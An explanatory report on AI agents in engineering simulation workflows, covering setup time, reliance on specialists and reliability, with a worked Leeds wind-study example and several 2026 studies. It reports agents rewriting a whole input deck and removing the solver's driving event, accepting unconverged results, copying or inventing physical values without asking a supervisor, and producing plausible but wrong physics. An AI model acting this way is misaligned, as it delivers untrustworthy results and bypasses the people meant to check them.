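# Human-supervised and fully automated simulation workflows: speed, reliance on specialists, reuse and reliability

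## What is a simulation workflow, and what does it mean to take people out of it?

A computer simulation predicts how a physical system will behave by solving equations that describe it. Engineers use simulations to estimate the wind around a planned tower, the stress in a steel bracket, or the spread of carbon dioxide injected into rock. The program that solves the equations numerically is called the solver. OpenFOAM, for example, is a solver for fluid flow, and GEOS is one for flow and deformation underground. Before the solver runs, someone has to turn a question into an input deck, the file or files that specify what to simulate and how. Afterwards, someone has to decide whether the output answers the question. A simulation workflow is the whole process, from question to conclusion.

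Specialists have long worked through that chain by hand, using scripts for the repetitive parts. In the past few years, researchers have begun to give it to AI agents, which are language models that act in a loop, writing files, running programs and reading the results. Some of these systems stop at set points and wait for an engineer, while others go from request to answer without human help. To compare the two, we first need some idea of what the specialists were doing.

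### One study, from question to conclusion

Suppose a developer plans a 25-metre block of flats in Leeds with a café at street level. Tall buildings can make the pavement around them windier, and the city council wants to know whether people will still be comfortable there. The council's *Draft Wind & Micro-climate Toolkit for Leeds* (2021) lists what a wind study should contain. For a building of this height, the council accepts either a wind-tunnel test or computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the simulation of moving air or water.

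The consultant first decides what question the study must answer. Leeds wants at least three cases: the existing site, the new block among its existing neighbours, and the new block together with schemes that already have planning permission. Each case needs at least 36 wind directions, which makes a minimum of 108 flow calculations before anyone tests a remedy. A typical mistake at this stage is to answer a narrower question, for instance by leaving out the approved tower next door, and this can happen even if every later step is done perfectly. There is also little written guidance for this stage. Blocken and Gualtieri (2012), in *Ten iterative steps for model development and evaluation*, compared the existing CFD guidelines with a ten-step account of good modelling practice and found that the guidelines dealt mainly with the last three steps (checking, quantifying uncertainty and evaluating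 the model). Anyone programming good practice into software will therefore find more rules for the end of a study than for its beginning.

The next step is to prepare the geometry and the mesh, which divides the air into small cells where the solver computes speed and pressure. The specialist decides how much of the city to include, how far the simulated air extends and where the cells must be small. Leeds asks for cells of 0.3 m or less near entrances and corners, and at least ten cells across a street. *Assessment of wind energy potential of buildings by CFD simulation* (2026) used about 6 million cells and a domain reaching 15 building heights downstream. With a tallest building of 80 m, that puts the outlet 1.2 km behind the site. If the domain is too short, air can flow back in through the outlet, as the *Fluidity Manual for indoor-outdoor exchanges and urban environment simulations*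 (2023) warns, while a very long domain takes more computing time. The cells on the façades in the wind-energy study were 0.5 m wide, which would be too coarse at the doors of the Leeds block. Cruder mistakes include a hole in the mesh or a drawing in millimetres that the software reads as metres.

Even the instructions need interpretation. Under the Leeds draft, CFD modellers are to include all buildings within 400 m of the edges of the site. Four paragraphs later, the area is given as 300 m from the site's centre. A consultant would ring the council or use the larger area. Software also has to resolve the conflict somehow, and the reader of the final report may never learn how.

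The physical models and boundary conditions define the flow that the solver simulates. The specialist must choose how to treat turbulence. Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes methods (RANS) compute the average flow and represent the eddies with a simplified model, while large-eddy simulation (LES) computes the larger eddies themselves. In *LES over RANS in building simulation for outdoor and indoor applications*, Blocken acknowledges that LES can be more accurate and reliable, but it needs much more computing and gives the user more to get right. The specialist also sets the ground roughness and the wind entering the domain, including how its speed rises with height. In *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a set of test tasks for AI agents around such choices. In one task, the agent must compare three values of ground roughness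 while keeping wind speed, direction, mesh and turbulence model the same. If the inlet speed changes in one case, all three can still run to the end, but the comparison is invalid.

Numerical settings control how the solver approximates the equations: the time step, the discretisation scheme and the point at which the calculation counts as finished. The usual mistake is to stop, or to start averaging, before the flow has settled. In another task by Qu and colleagues, the agent reads 64 probes over six consecutive one-minute windows and has to find the earliest time at which wind speed drifts by no more than 5% and turbulent energy by no more than 2%.

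The run itself can also need a person's attention. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026), about software that simulates masses of grains, describes runs of hours or days during which the modeller watches the output, interrupts when something looks wrong, fixes the script and submits it again. A modeller who stops watching can lose days to a calculation that went wrong in its first hour. After several restarts, the modeller can also easily use a file left over from an earlier attempt by mistake.

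The main checking starts when the solver stops. The specialist repeats the calculation on a finer mesh, confirms that as much air leaves the domain as enters it, and looks at whether the flow makes sense. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) recommends that training for people who develop, run and analyse simulations include how to recognise unrealistic results. The absence of an error message doesn't show that a result is right, because a run can finish without any warning and still be wrong (a silent error).

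What the council wants is one number per location. For each wind direction the consultant takes the ratio of the wind speed 1.5 m above the ground to an undisturbed reference speed, and combines these ratios with the local wind statistics. If the wind comes from direction $i$ a fraction $p_i$ of the time, if its speed follows a Weibull distribution with scale $c_i$ and shape $k_i$, and if the speed ratio at the café is $r_i$, then the share of time in which the wind at the café exceeds a speed $v$ is

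$$P(v)=\sum_{i=1}^{36} p_i \exp\left[-\left(\frac{v}{r_i c_i}\right)^{k_i}\right]$$

The consultant tries values of $v$ until $P(v)$ equals 5%. Because $v$ enters the formula only through $v/r_i$, an error that raises every ratio by 10% also raises the resulting $v$ by 10%. Measuring the reference speed where buildings already slow the air could cause such an error. A doorway with a true value of 5.6 m/s would then come out at about 6.2 m/s, above the Leeds limit of 6 m/s for entrances.

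Extraction can also fail when an agent saves the data incorrectly. In a wind-direction task by Qu and colleagues, an agent running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had velocity samples for 20 times, 52 probes and 3 components, but at one point its results file held only a 52-by-3 array. The time dimension was missing, so nobody could have recomputed the statistics from that file. A programmed check flagged the mismatch, and the agent exported the data again.

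The last stage is the conclusion. Leeds City Council sets wind speed limits of 2.5 m/s for frequent outdoor sitting, 4 m/s for occasional sitting, 6 m/s for standing and 8 m/s for walking. It also sets a safety limit of 15 m/s, which the wind may exceed only 0.022% of the time, or about two hours a year. Someone must decide which category the café terrace belongs to. Judging it as occasional seating would allow a terrace too windy for a café, even if every computed number were correct. The council also states that such studies will always need a wind engineer's judgement, particularly on matters its guidance does not cover.

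### Scripts, workflow managers and agents

"Automation" covers several ways for software to take over this work. One is a fixed script, which runs the same commands in the same order each time. For the Leeds study, a script could run the simulation for each of the 36 wind directions and collect the ratios from each run. If a run fails, the script either stops or continues, depending on how it was programmed.

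A workflow manager tracks the dependencies between jobs and has programmed responses to failure, such as restarting a failed run with a smaller time step. It can handle only the failures its programmers anticipated, and it always responds to a given failure in the same way.

An agent chooses its own steps. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) includes a trace of an agent, running on the model deepseek-v4-flash, writing a GEOS input deck for a textbook problem in which one fluid pushes another through rock. The agent searched the GEOS example library, got 18 hits, opened a closely related example and adapted its parameters. It then ran a syntax checker without being told to, found a missing attribute and fixed it. It also left completeness errors in the deck, of a kind that an automatic check at the end would have caught.

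The harness is the program around the model. As Qu and colleagues define it, the harness determines what information the model receives, which tools it can call, when checks take place and when work stops. An experiment's success rate measures the model and harness together. Qu and colleagues, for example, got better results from the same model with a different harness.

Many systems called agents combine a language model with ordinary code. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes one that runs simulations of carbon dioxide storage with GEOS. The language model interprets the request, writes the parts of the input deck that no fixed rule covers and suggests repairs. Ordinary code calculates the initial pressures, converts units, checks the deck and picks the next stage by fixed rules. The developers had good reason to limit the model's role. During development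 they let the system regenerate a whole deck to get rid of some warnings, and the rewrite also removed the event that drove the solver, so GEOS exited without taking a time step. A fixed script would have avoided this error because it would never have rewritten the deck, but for the same reason it would not have repaired a faulty one.

### How much is left to people

The kind of automation doesn't determine how much control people have. For example, a person can approve every action an agent takes, while a simple script can run for years without anyone looking at its output. The table shows what four degrees of autonomy would look like in the Leeds study.

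| Degree of autonomy | What the person does | What the software does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | Approves the mesh, each boundary condition and each rerun | One step at a time |
| A few human gates, with escalation on failure | Approves the specification and the plan; decides when the software is stuck | Builds, runs and repairs the model |
| Review of the final result only | Signs off the comfort map before it goes to the council | Everything up to the finished report |
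| No review | Writes the request | Everything, including delivery |

A human gate is a point at which the workflow stops until a person approves. In *MarkovSim*, Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026) designed a harness with gates for structural simulations in the engineering program Abaqus. An engineer first confirms the problem specification and then approves the modelling plan. After that, the agent works mostly alone, but it asks a question when it is uncertain, when a decision is important enough to need engineering judgement, or when a step has failed a fixed number of times.

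Escalation brings in a person only when the software detects a problem. The Leeds run with the wrong inlet speed is not escalated, because it produces no problem for the software to detect. If escalation is the only human contact in a workflow, nobody checks the runs that raise no alarm.

Surveys of AI in science divide the autonomy scale differently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*, distinguish constrained autonomy, where a person sets all goals and verifies all outputs, shared autonomy, where a person filters and validates what the system proposes, and full autonomy. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, link levels of autonomy to stages of research. This suits simulation well, since a team might let software build the mesh but choose the research question itself. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in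 Research*, a handbook page for researchers at Harvard, recommends putting review points between stages, matching the agent's autonomy to the stakes, and keeping fuller autonomy for well-defined tasks where little can go wrong.

These labels are used loosely. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, "full" autonomy still allows minimal direction by a person. Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, apply "human-in-the-loop" to vibe coding, in which someone describes what they want in conversation and accepts the code mainly because it runs. That person may not check the physics. In the tests of MarkovSim, the "engineer" who answered the agent's questions was another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, reviewing the work of the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lei and colleagues say so and have sensible reasons. A human expert might already know the published answer to a benchmark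 problem, and could not review three attempts at it independently. Still, the tests measured an AI reviewer, so they don't establish how much a human engineer would have caught or missed.

From here on, a human-in-the-loop workflow is one in which a person must decide, correct or approve something at least once before work can continue. A compulsory sign-off at the end counts, because the result cannot be delivered without it. Writing the request does not count, nor does an optional review after delivery. A fully automated workflow goes from request to delivered result with no human decision in between. MarkovSim is therefore a design for human-in-the-loop work that its authors tested as a fully automated workflow, with an AI reviewer. A workflow that involves a person only when it escalates counts as fully automated on the runs where it never does so.

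### Verification, validation and fidelity to the request

Judging whether a simulation is right involves several questions, and a workflow can pass on one and fail on another. Verification means checking whether the solver has solved the equations correctly. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), teaching material from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, divides it into two parts. Code verification tests the program against problems with known solutions, and solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular result. To estimate that error, the Leeds consultant might compute the wind speed at the café door on three meshes, halving the cell size each time, and get 5.2, 5.6 and 5.7 m/s. The change shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1 m/s, a factor of four, as it should with a second-order method. If that pattern continues, the remaining error is about a third of the last change,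 or 0.03 m/s.

Validation means using measurements to check whether the equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose. In ASME's example, someone who wants a traffic model to predict rush hour should test it on rush-hour data rather than data from a quiet Sunday morning. In the wind study, the consultant would compare the simulated speed at the café door with a measurement on a scale model in a wind tunnel. For buildings between 30 and 60 m, Leeds requires both simulation and wind-tunnel testing, and an explanation of any disagreement between them. Eichler (2019) reported that the City of London had gone further by requiring separate consultants for the wind tunnel and CFD.

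Fidelity to the request means that the simulation that ran is the one somebody asked for. Suppose a council wants to simulate a site with a new block, but the software simulates the existing site. Even if the mesh study is flawless and the speeds match measurements taken on the street, the result is useless for the decision. Taverniers and colleagues keep fidelity separate from physical checks for the same reason. In their example, a plausible value for the permeability of rock is assigned to the wrong region, and no test of plausible ranges would find the error.

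Terminology varies here too. NASA defines verification as compliance with requirements and specifications, so a departure from a written specification could count as a verification failure. A separate name is useful because requests often leave out details that a language model will then fill in. In an example from Lei and colleagues, a model was asked for a cube under compression, with no size, material or load given. It returned 193 lines of code for a 10 mm steel cube compressed by 0.5 mm. These choices were reasonable, but the request had specified none of them. With a gate at the start, the agent asked about the missing details before building anything.

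Logging the assumptions helps, but the log can be incomplete. The system that Lie and colleagues built for simulating underground reservoirs records the choices it makes for the user, but it misses some that are set by the simulator's defaults. Two simulations can be physically valid and match the wording of the request, yet describe different situations.

### What to compare

When software takes over decisions that people used to make, it can affect setup time, the need for specialists, reuse and reliability. Setup time is the time from a request to a simulation that is ready to run, excluding the solver's run time. The need for specialists concerns whose knowledge the work requires and at which stages, and it may stay the same even when specialists spend fewer hours on the work. Reuse is the ability to apply a workflow to another building, physical problem or solver without rebuilding it.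 Reliability is how often the delivered conclusion is right for its purpose. It depends on verification, validation and fidelity together, and the solver's exit status is evidence for only a small part of it.

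## How much time does automation save?

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego timed two geoscientists and an AI agent on the same task, writing an input deck for GEOS (*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, June 2026). One geoscientist took about 180 minutes to finish, and the agent produced a deck of similar quality in about 5 minutes, a 36-fold difference. That difference is for one step of one easy study, and the saving over a whole study is much smaller.

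### How SIGA works

The agent was Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running on the model deepseek-v4-flash. The researchers added an adapter called SIGA (Simulator Interface Grounding Adapter), which leaves the model and the agent's loop unchanged. It gives the agent a good knowledge of the GEOS input language, which general-purpose agents lack. Taverniers and colleagues counted roughly 275 element types and nearly 3,000 attributes in the version of the language they used. Some names are almost the same (DruckerPrager, ExtendedDruckerPrager, ViscoDruckerPrager), and a name defined in one section of the deck has to match its uses in the others. If someone misspells the name of the place where fluid enters the rock, GEOS can still run, but no fluid will enter.

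SIGA has four parts, and the researchers can switch each one on or off:

- a cheat sheet of solver names, material models and common mistakes, which stays in the model's instructions the whole time;
- a search tool that finds documentation and example decks by meaning, for cases where the agent doesn't know the right GEOS term;
- a validator, which the agent can call while it writes, to check the deck against the formal rules of the input language;
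- a stop check, which applies the same rules when the agent tries to finish and sends it back to work if the deck is empty or invalid, up to a fixed number of times.

The researchers scored each deck from 0 to 1 for similarity to a reference deck. On ten harder tasks, with three runs each, Claude Code averaged 0.720 without SIGA and 0.768 with the cheat sheet and validator. The standard deviation between runs fell from 0.081 to 0.005. The best version, whose texts an AI had rewritten after reading logs of earlier runs, averaged 0.789. Most of the gain came from two tasks on which Claude Code had done badly without SIGA, in one case because it delivered a file that no program could read. On easier tasks SIGA made little difference, and the search tool slightly lowered the scores.

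### The timing study

The timed task was the Buckley–Leverett problem, a one-dimensional exercise in which carbon dioxide pushes brine through rock. The reference deck has two files and 233 lines. The two volunteers were graduate-level geoscientists new to GEOS. They received the same introduction as the agent and the same copy of the GEOS source files, from which the researchers had removed the answers. Each had a one-hour session, including about ten minutes of explanations and setup. The researchers discouraged chatbot use, and the browser histories show no visits to chatbots.

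Neither geoscientist got as far as the second file. One of them, Expert 1, later came back without a time limit and finished both.

| Who wrote the deck | Minutes | Score, first file | Score, whole deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1, one-hour session | 48.2 | 0.812 | 0.540 |
| Expert 2, one-hour session | 46.7 | 0.781 | 0.527 |
| Expert 1, no time limit | about 180 | 0.689 | 0.931 |
| Claude Code without SIGA | about 7 | 0.889 | 0.751 |
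| Claude Code with SIGA (cheat sheet and validator) | about 5 | at least 0.90 | at least 0.90 |

Nearly all of the time saving came from the coding agent, which needed 7 minutes without the SIGA adapter. Adding SIGA saved another two minutes and, more importantly, raised the score for the whole deck from 0.751 to at least 0.90. The agent is also cheap to run. In a related experiment, 64 runs on GEOS tasks cost about $4.20, or less than seven cents each.

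The geoscientists spent much of their time learning GEOS's conventions for naming and structure. Expert 1 said two-thirds of the time went to the sections that control outputs and the timing of events, and had to read the solver's source code to find the name of one output field. Both geoscientists worked mainly from the documentation, while the agent worked from finished example decks. The geoscientists also found an example that closely resembled the required deck, and Expert 1 used it as a template.

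### What the factor of 36 compares

The factor of 36 compares an agent with someone learning the software. A GEOS developer estimated that an experienced user would need under 30 minutes for a simple Buckley–Leverett deck, starting from a deck known to work. The agent is at most about six times as fast as such a user.

The developer estimated that a person needs "a couple of days" for decks that combine several kinds of physics, but the agent doesn't reliably finish those decks. With the cheat sheet and validator, it averaged 337 seconds and a score of 0.921 on the easier tasks, and 340 seconds and a score of 0.768 on the harder ones. On one hydraulic-fracturing task, every version of the agent scored 0.013. The agent stopped after about the same time whether or not it had solved the problem, so its times on hard tasks can't be compared with the time a person needs to get the deck right.

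The study is also very small. It covers one task from the easy end of the benchmark, and only one person worked on it without a time limit, having already spent an hour on it. The researchers call the result a calibration rather than a head-to-head ranking.

A further difficulty is what the score measures. The scoring program, TreeSim, treats a deck as a tree of nested elements. For an element with others nested inside it, the score is

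$$s = 0.3\,a + 0.7\,\bar{s} - 0.1\,\frac{n_{\text{extra}}}{n_{\text{ref}}+n_{\text{extra}}}$$

where $a$ is the share of its settings that match the reference, $\bar{s}$ is the average score of the elements inside it, $n_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of elements that should be there and $n_{\text{extra}}$ is the number of surplus ones. An element with nothing inside it simply scores $a$. Each setting either matches or doesn't. If one setting out of ten is wrong, $a$ is 0.9, whether the error is a different name for an output file or an injection rate a thousand times too high. The researchers warn that a deck with a score of 0.8 may not run at all.

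The score can also penalise harmless differences. Expert 1's first file scored 0.812 after the one-hour session but 0.689 in the finished deck, even though the whole finished deck scored 0.931. Expert 1 may have divided the content between the two files differently from the reference. That would lower the score for a single file but not for the whole deck, because TreeSim merges the files before comparing decks. The study therefore shows that the agent and Expert 1 wrote decks about equally similar to the reference, but not whether either deck gave the right saturation profile or how long it would have taken to check.

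The timing ran from when the geoscientist or agent received a detailed specification to when the deck was complete, so it excluded the time spent deciding what to simulate and with which values. In the Leeds wind study, equivalent timing would start only after the consultant had settled on the three cases and 36 wind directions and resolved the contradiction between the council's two distances.

### Geometry and meshing

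The Buckley–Leverett problem also needs almost no geometry. A few lines in the deck define a column 10 centimetres long and divide it into 1,000 equal cells. Simulating a real component usually starts from a manufacturing drawing, which contains far more detail than the simulation can use. *Unstructured Mesh Tools for Fusion Energy System Design* (2026) describes a drawing of a fusion-reactor component with thousands of parts, of which a heat-load analysis needs only some. In another example, the simulation of a radio-frequency antenna, the bolt holes can be removed but certain slots have to stay because they shape the field. It takes some knowledge of the physics to tell which of these small openings matter.

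How much of an analyst's time goes into such work? Hardwick, Clay and colleagues (2005), in *DART System Analysis*, collected estimates from 23 analysts at Sandia National Laboratories, an American engineering and weapons laboratory. The analysts estimated how long each of ten steps took and how often they had to go back to an earlier one. Weighted by the laboratory's mix of work, the shares of engineering time were:

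| Work | Share of engineering time |
|---|---|
| Creating, simplifying and dividing up the geometry | 57% |
| Making and repairing the mesh | 20% |
| Setting parameters, assembling the model and writing input files | 13% |
| Submitting and monitoring runs | 4% |
| Processing results | 5% |
| Archiving | 1% |

SIGA automates part of the third row. If software did everything in that row instantly, the analyst would still have about 87% of the work and would finish only about 1.16 times as fast, compared with more than four times as fast if software handled geometry and meshing instantly.

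These shares are rough because the analysts estimated their times from memory, and the estimates for similar problems varied widely. They also depend on the field. In heat-transfer work, where simpler meshes were usually good enough, processing the results took the largest share, at 37%. Only one of the 34 data sets concerned fluid flow, so the table is weak evidence of how time is split in a wind study.

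The figures are also more than twenty years old, and meshing software has improved since. Sandia National Laboratories later worked on making a mesh within a day, partly by switching to tetrahedral cells, which software can generate more easily than brick-shaped ones. But according to *Polyhedral Meshes Make Complex Computer Modeling More Efficient*, an undated Sandia project description, meshing is still the biggest single bottleneck in completing simulations.

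Automation works well when the shapes resemble each other. *FeaGPT* (2025) describes an AI system that meshed 432 variations of an aircraft wing at about 34 seconds each, and the whole study took about four hours of computing. A person making the meshes one at a time would take far longer, but an engineer could also write a script to mesh a single family of wings. The fusion drawing is a harder test for an agent because someone has to decide what to leave out before meshing can begin.

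### Choosing numerical settings

After setup, an agent's choice of numerical settings can also save or waste time. A mesh that is too coarse gives an inaccurate answer, and one that is too fine can waste hours of computing. *SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could find a setting that was accurate enough without using too much computation on trial runs.

The main comparison used 11 simulators for fluids, solids, heat and plasmas. In each task, a language model chose one setting, such as the cell size, the time step or the tolerance at which an iterative calculation stops. It had either a single attempt or up to ten. After each attempt, it received feedback on whether the run had converged, how much the result differed from one at finer resolution, and how much computing it had used so far. The alternative was a plain scan, in which a program tries a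 range of values without a language model.

With a single guess, the five models found an acceptable setting in 45% to 62% of tasks. Repeated attempts raised this to 66% to 81%. GPT-5 did best in both cases. But on average the repeated attempts used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computing as the scan. Cao and colleagues counted the solver's arithmetic operations, so this figure leaves out the time the models took to choose settings.

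Going straight to a very fine mesh to be safe can take far more computing than working up from a coarse one. Suppose each mesh in a series halves the cell size of the one before, which makes a run take eight times as much computing, and the third mesh is fine enough. A scan that starts with the coarsest mesh and stops at the third uses $1 + 8 + 64 = 73$ units of computing. A model that goes straight to the fourth mesh uses 512 units on one run. Cao and colleagues observed models being overcautious in this way, but also skipping intermediate meshes to save computing and accepting results that hadn't converged.

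Agents may be better at tuning than this comparison suggests. The models used less computing than Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical search method, and for some solver-specific settings they slightly beat the scan when the accuracy requirement was low. The newest model with a stated date was the August 2025 version of GPT-5, well behind the best models of December 2026. The models also had no tools, whereas a real agent could run the scan itself, as Cao and colleagues recommend. How an agent uses the scan still matters. When the researchers let a model choose the starting point for a search program, the success rate rose by 8.6%, but the search used twice as much computing because the model started with settings that were finer than necessary.

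### From setup time to a whole study

Announcements about AI in research often give a single figure for an entire workflow. According to MarketScale's *Argonne's AI agents push materials R&D toward days-long cycles*, Argonne National Laboratory claims that agents have cut a simulation workflow for finding new materials from "months or years" to "days". Judging such a claim requires knowing how much of the original time went into setup, computing and checking, and whether the new workflow still includes all three.

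Consider a study with 180 minutes of setup, 60 minutes of computing and 60 minutes of checking by an engineer. The setup time matches Expert 1's, and the other two figures are invented for the example. The study takes 300 minutes. If an agent does the setup in 5 minutes, the total falls to 125, so the speed-up is

$$\frac{180+60+60}{5+60+60}=\frac{300}{125}=2.4$$

Setup is 36 times as fast, but the whole study is only 2.4 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, the parts of a job that don't get faster limit the speed-up of the whole. Even if setup took no time, the study would take 120 minutes, a speed-up of 2.5. For the experienced user who needs 30 minutes for setup, the total falls from 150 to 125 minutes, a speed-up of 1.2.

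The share of time saved also depends heavily on the computing time. If each of the 108 flow calculations in the Leeds study took an hour and they ran one after another, computing would take four and a half days. Saving three hours of setup would then shorten the study by less than 3%.

In the 300-minute study, checking originally takes up a fifth of the time. Once the agent does the setup, it takes up almost half. Dropping the check as well would leave 65 minutes:

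$$\frac{300}{5+60}\approx 4.6$$

Once the agent handles the setup, removing the check nearly doubles the speed-up, but making the agent even faster would barely change it.

The incentive is even stronger if the team counts the engineer's hours. Suppose the engineer can do other work while the agent and the solver run. A manual study takes four hours of the engineer's time, so an engineer can complete two in an eight-hour day. If the agent does the setup, only the hour of checking is left for the engineer, who can then complete eight. A team that wants a ninth study in a day has to find another engineer, check faster or leave some results unchecked.

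Scientists have seen a similar shift when using coding agents to modernise research software, the subject of OpenAI's field report *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (July 2026). The main qualification in *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, The Decoder's article on the report's eight case studies, is that much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results. The report covers software maintenance, mostly in the life sciences, so it doesn't measure how long checking a simulation takes.

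The example so far assumes that the first attempt passes the check, but analysts often have to return to earlier steps. Estimates collected by Hardwick and colleagues imply about 12 visits to the meshing step in an average analysis, and problems found late took more effort to fix. If the engineer rejects four out of ten of the agent's attempts, and each rejection means repeating the setup, the computing and the check, the average study needs about 1.7 attempts and 208 minutes. The speed-up over a manual study that passes the first time then falls from 2.4 to 1.4. Without the check, the speed-up would be 4.6, but the engineer would have rejected four out of ten of the delivered results.

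## Does automation remove the need for specialists?

Specialists operate simulation software, choose the physics that a model should include, recognise and reject bad results, and write down what they know so that colleagues or machines can use it. Agents are already good at operating well-documented software, but they are less dependable at choosing the physics and noticing errors. Some of their success also depends on knowledge that specialists wrote down for them.

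### Operating the software

Early simulation agents came with a lot of special machinery. Their developers typically divided the work between several language models, with roles such as planner, writer and reviewer, and gave them a searchable library about one solver. Often they also told the models to reflect on their own output before going on. Building such a system takes someone who knows both the solver and language models. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, tested whether a general-purpose coding agent can do without it. (CAE stands for computer-aided engineering.)

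One study gave four coding agents the same prompt template and access to the simulation solvers, then compared their results with the published results of specialised systems. The largest test, FoamBench, has 110 OpenFOAM cases. A case counts as solved only if the computed flow is close enough to a reference solution. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, solved 96.4% of the cases, compared with 88.2% for a specialised multi-agent system. The weakest of the four coding agents, running on Qwen3.5-Plus, solved 77.2%.

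The 8-point lead is not all due to the simpler design. The 88.2% comes from an earlier publication that used an older language model, and a better model might have raised that figure. Shi and Zhang also ran each configuration only once. Their test of reflection is a fairer comparison because they kept the model and the harness the same. Telling the agent to reflect on its files before starting the solver left the success rate unchanged at 96.4%.

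The agent solved many more cases when it could run the software and correct its mistakes. Most FoamBench cases need at least two commands, one to make the mesh and one to start the solver. The agent solved 71.8% of the cases with a limit of two commands and 96.4% with a limit of ten. When a file is missing or a keyword is wrong, OpenFOAM stops with an error message, which the agent can use to repair the case.

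Agents had more trouble with other software. In COMSOL, a commercial program for problems that combine several kinds of physics, the best coding agents solved only five of 15 tasks, the same number as the specialised system. Liang, Groll and Sin (2026), in *Large Language Model Agent for User-Friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, connected Claude Sonnet 4.0 to a commercial simulator for chemical plants. The agent could build a process for separating water and methanol, either step by step in conversation or from a single prompt, which makes the simulator more accessible to beginners. But it also oversimplified and made calculation errors, so Liang and colleagues still want an expert to oversee the work. Both results come from models weaker than today's best.

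For standard problems in well-documented software, a person no longer needs to know the solver's file formats to get a simulation running. But error messages only help with mistakes the software can detect, and it often can't detect a poor choice of physics.

### Choosing the physics

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) is a case study of a newcomer who relied on AI for the physics of a simulation. The researcher had a background in electrical engineering and some programming experience, but had taken no courses in fluid mechanics or heat transfer and had never used a finite-element program. The task was to simulate a furnace in which graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, grows on copper foil. Methane, diluted with argon and hydrogen, flows through a hot tube at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure and leaves carbon on the foil. In April and May 2026, the researcher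 worked in MOOSE, an open-source program for coupled physics, with two AI assistants, GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) and Claude Opus 4.6.

When the researcher asked for the whole simulation in a single prompt, neither assistant produced one that converged. The researcher then built the model in six stages: temperature, methane transport, gas flow, heat and flow together, methane transport in gas of varying density, and finally the reactions on the copper. At each stage, the model had to pass a numerical test, fixed in advance, before the next stage began. Both assistants eventually reached a working model this way.

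One serious error on the way concerned how the gas carries methane along the tube. If $\rho$ is the density of the gas, $u$ its velocity and $Y$ the share of methane in its mass, the flow of methane is $\rho u Y$. Both assistants at first left out the density and used $uY$, which is acceptable only if the density is constant. Here the gas warms from 300 K to 1,273 K and expands about fourfold. In steady flow along the tube, without reactions or diffusion, the correct equation is

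$$\frac{d(\rho u Y)}{dx}=0$$

The mass flow $\rho u$ is the same everywhere, so the methane share $Y$ must be too. With the wrong equation, $d(uY)/dx=0$, the share falls to a quarter of its initial value as the gas speeds up fourfold, although nothing has consumed any methane.

The actual simulations included diffusion and gave different patterns. With the wrong term, the methane share dipped by less than 1%, but the dip was at the copper foil, where the reaction should consume methane. An attempted fix effectively removed transport by the flow, and the methane share then fell to about 27% of its inlet value in much of the heated zone. Both patterns looked like real chemistry. Chiang and He call such a result a "false summit", meaning that the simulation converges and looks plausible but the physics is wrong.

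A simple test for this error is to switch off the reactions and see whether methane still disappears. Correcting it took more work, because the MOOSE component the assistants had chosen had no input for density. In one run, the solution involved writing a new component in C++.

In some runs, the prompts also contained four instructions drawn from the literature. One was to include density in the transport equation, and another was to model hydrogen etching away the graphene. The table shows the effect of adding these instructions.

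| | GPT, no instructions | GPT, with instructions | Claude, no instructions | Claude, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for stages 1–5 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Prompts for the final stage | 23 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Major corrections started by the researcher | 12 | 4–5 | 12 | 5–6 |

With the instructions, the final stage took 91% fewer prompts with GPT and 64% fewer with Claude. The researcher still had to initiate four to six major corrections. The same person did all the runs, so experience from the earlier ones may have distorted the comparison.

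The newcomer still relied on specialist knowledge, which came from the literature, the stage tests and Chiang and He's earlier experiments with the real reactor. The project is also a single case study, with one researcher and one problem. Nobody has calibrated the reaction rates against measured growth, so the finished model cannot predict how fast graphene will grow.

An agent that lacks a physical value could also ask someone for it. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, which introduced SIGA, includes an experiment on how often this happens. The researchers removed facts from the briefs for eight GEOS tasks. A milder version left out 89 values, all software defaults and standard numerical settings. A harsher version left out 184 values, including densities, porosities and permeabilities, and cut the text by half. The geometry, loads and simulation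 duration stayed in.

In 32 of the 64 main runs, the agent could put questions to a supervisor who had the full brief, but it did so in only one. The instructions may have discouraged questions, since they mentioned that each one takes up the researcher's time and told the agent to infer values where it could. The researchers therefore repeated the 32 runs with neutral instructions, and the agent again consulted the supervisor in only one. The supervisor was another instance of the agent's own model, deepseek-v4-flash, so the experiment measures how often the agent asks questions, but not how well it would work with a human colleague.

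The agent searched the GEOS example files and copied values from similar problems instead of asking the supervisor. For one task, the researchers checked 26 of the missing values and found 15 in the examples. Copying worked fairly well on these textbook problems. With the cheat sheet and validator, the similarity score fell from 0.92 to about 0.83, and access to the supervisor made almost no difference. Copying could do more harm in a real project. A permeability of $10^{-12}$ m² appears in 51 of the example files, but the rock at a particular storage site may have a different permeability.

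The SIGA experiment suggests that letting the agent decide whether to ask is risky, at least when plausible values are easily available. A compulsory gate at the start, like the one in MarkovSim, removes that choice.

An agent may make values up if it has no examples to copy from. *PDE-Agents* (2026) tested this with three fictional materials, whose properties no language model could have learned. Without a source, the agent invented values that were physically wrong. It scored about 2.9 times as high for material property accuracy when it had access to a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, but someone first had to put the right properties into that database.

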